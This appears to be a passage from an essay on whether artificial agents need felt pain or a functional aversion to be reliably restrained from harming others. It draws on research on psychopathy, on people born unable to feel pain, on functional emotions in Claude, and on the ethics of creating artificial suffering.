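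Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who helped propose vulnerable robots, also connect good conduct with feeling, but they think engineers might build machines that feel. In 2019 they suggested that a machine that had to regulate its own body to survive could develop something like feeling.

Véliz mainly asked whether an algorithm can be a moral agent, answerable for what it does. She argued that it cannot, because it doesn't know what it is to be hurt. She may be right, but we couldn't infer from that how such a system will behave, since guard dogs aren't answerable for their conduct either and some are much safer than others.

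Psychopaths are a problem for the view that feeling pain is enough to produce restraint. They have the nervous system that Stewart considers essential, and they feel their own pain. In 2013 Jean Decety and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 prisoners who were looking at pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. In prisoners with high psychopathy scores, the brain areas linked to pain responded normally when they imagined the accident happening to themselves, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to someone else. Psychopaths seem to lack a connection between another person's pain and their own choices. Yoshida and Man's vulnerable agents lacked a similar connection unless the researchers built it in.

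Whether felt pain is necessary is harder to test. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that 12 of them could judge pain from faces about as well as other people. They did worse, and responded less emotionally, when they watched injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. Those with more general empathy did better. So experience of pain seems to help most when the victim shows no distress, but other knowledge can partly replace it. But these people have felt grief and fear, so the study doesn't show what a system that had never felt anything could do.

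A functional account defines aversion by what it does. Aversion arises when the agent believes that someone is suffering, makes harmful actions less likely, and is hard to argue away. The functional emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues measured in Claude meet parts of this description, whether or not Claude feels them. Someone who holds this view can accept Stewart's worry about reliability and treat it as an engineering problem. If strategic kindness is unreliable because a new calculation can end it, designers should make the aversion hard for the agent to reason away, which feeling doesn't guarantee even in people.

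Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, point out that the model behind a chatbot computes each reply afresh from the text it receives, and that no concern for the user persists between replies. For restraint, where the disposition is stored matters more than whether concern persists. An aversion built into the weights is available for every reply, while one that a company writes into a chatbot's persona file lasts until somebody edits the file.

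None of the experiments with artificial agents measured feeling, so they can't show that it adds anything to restraint. If it does, building agents that feel would still raise a moral problem. An agent that suffered whenever it believed someone else was suffering would add its own pain to the victim's, and a company might run millions of copies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued on similar grounds for a ban until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.
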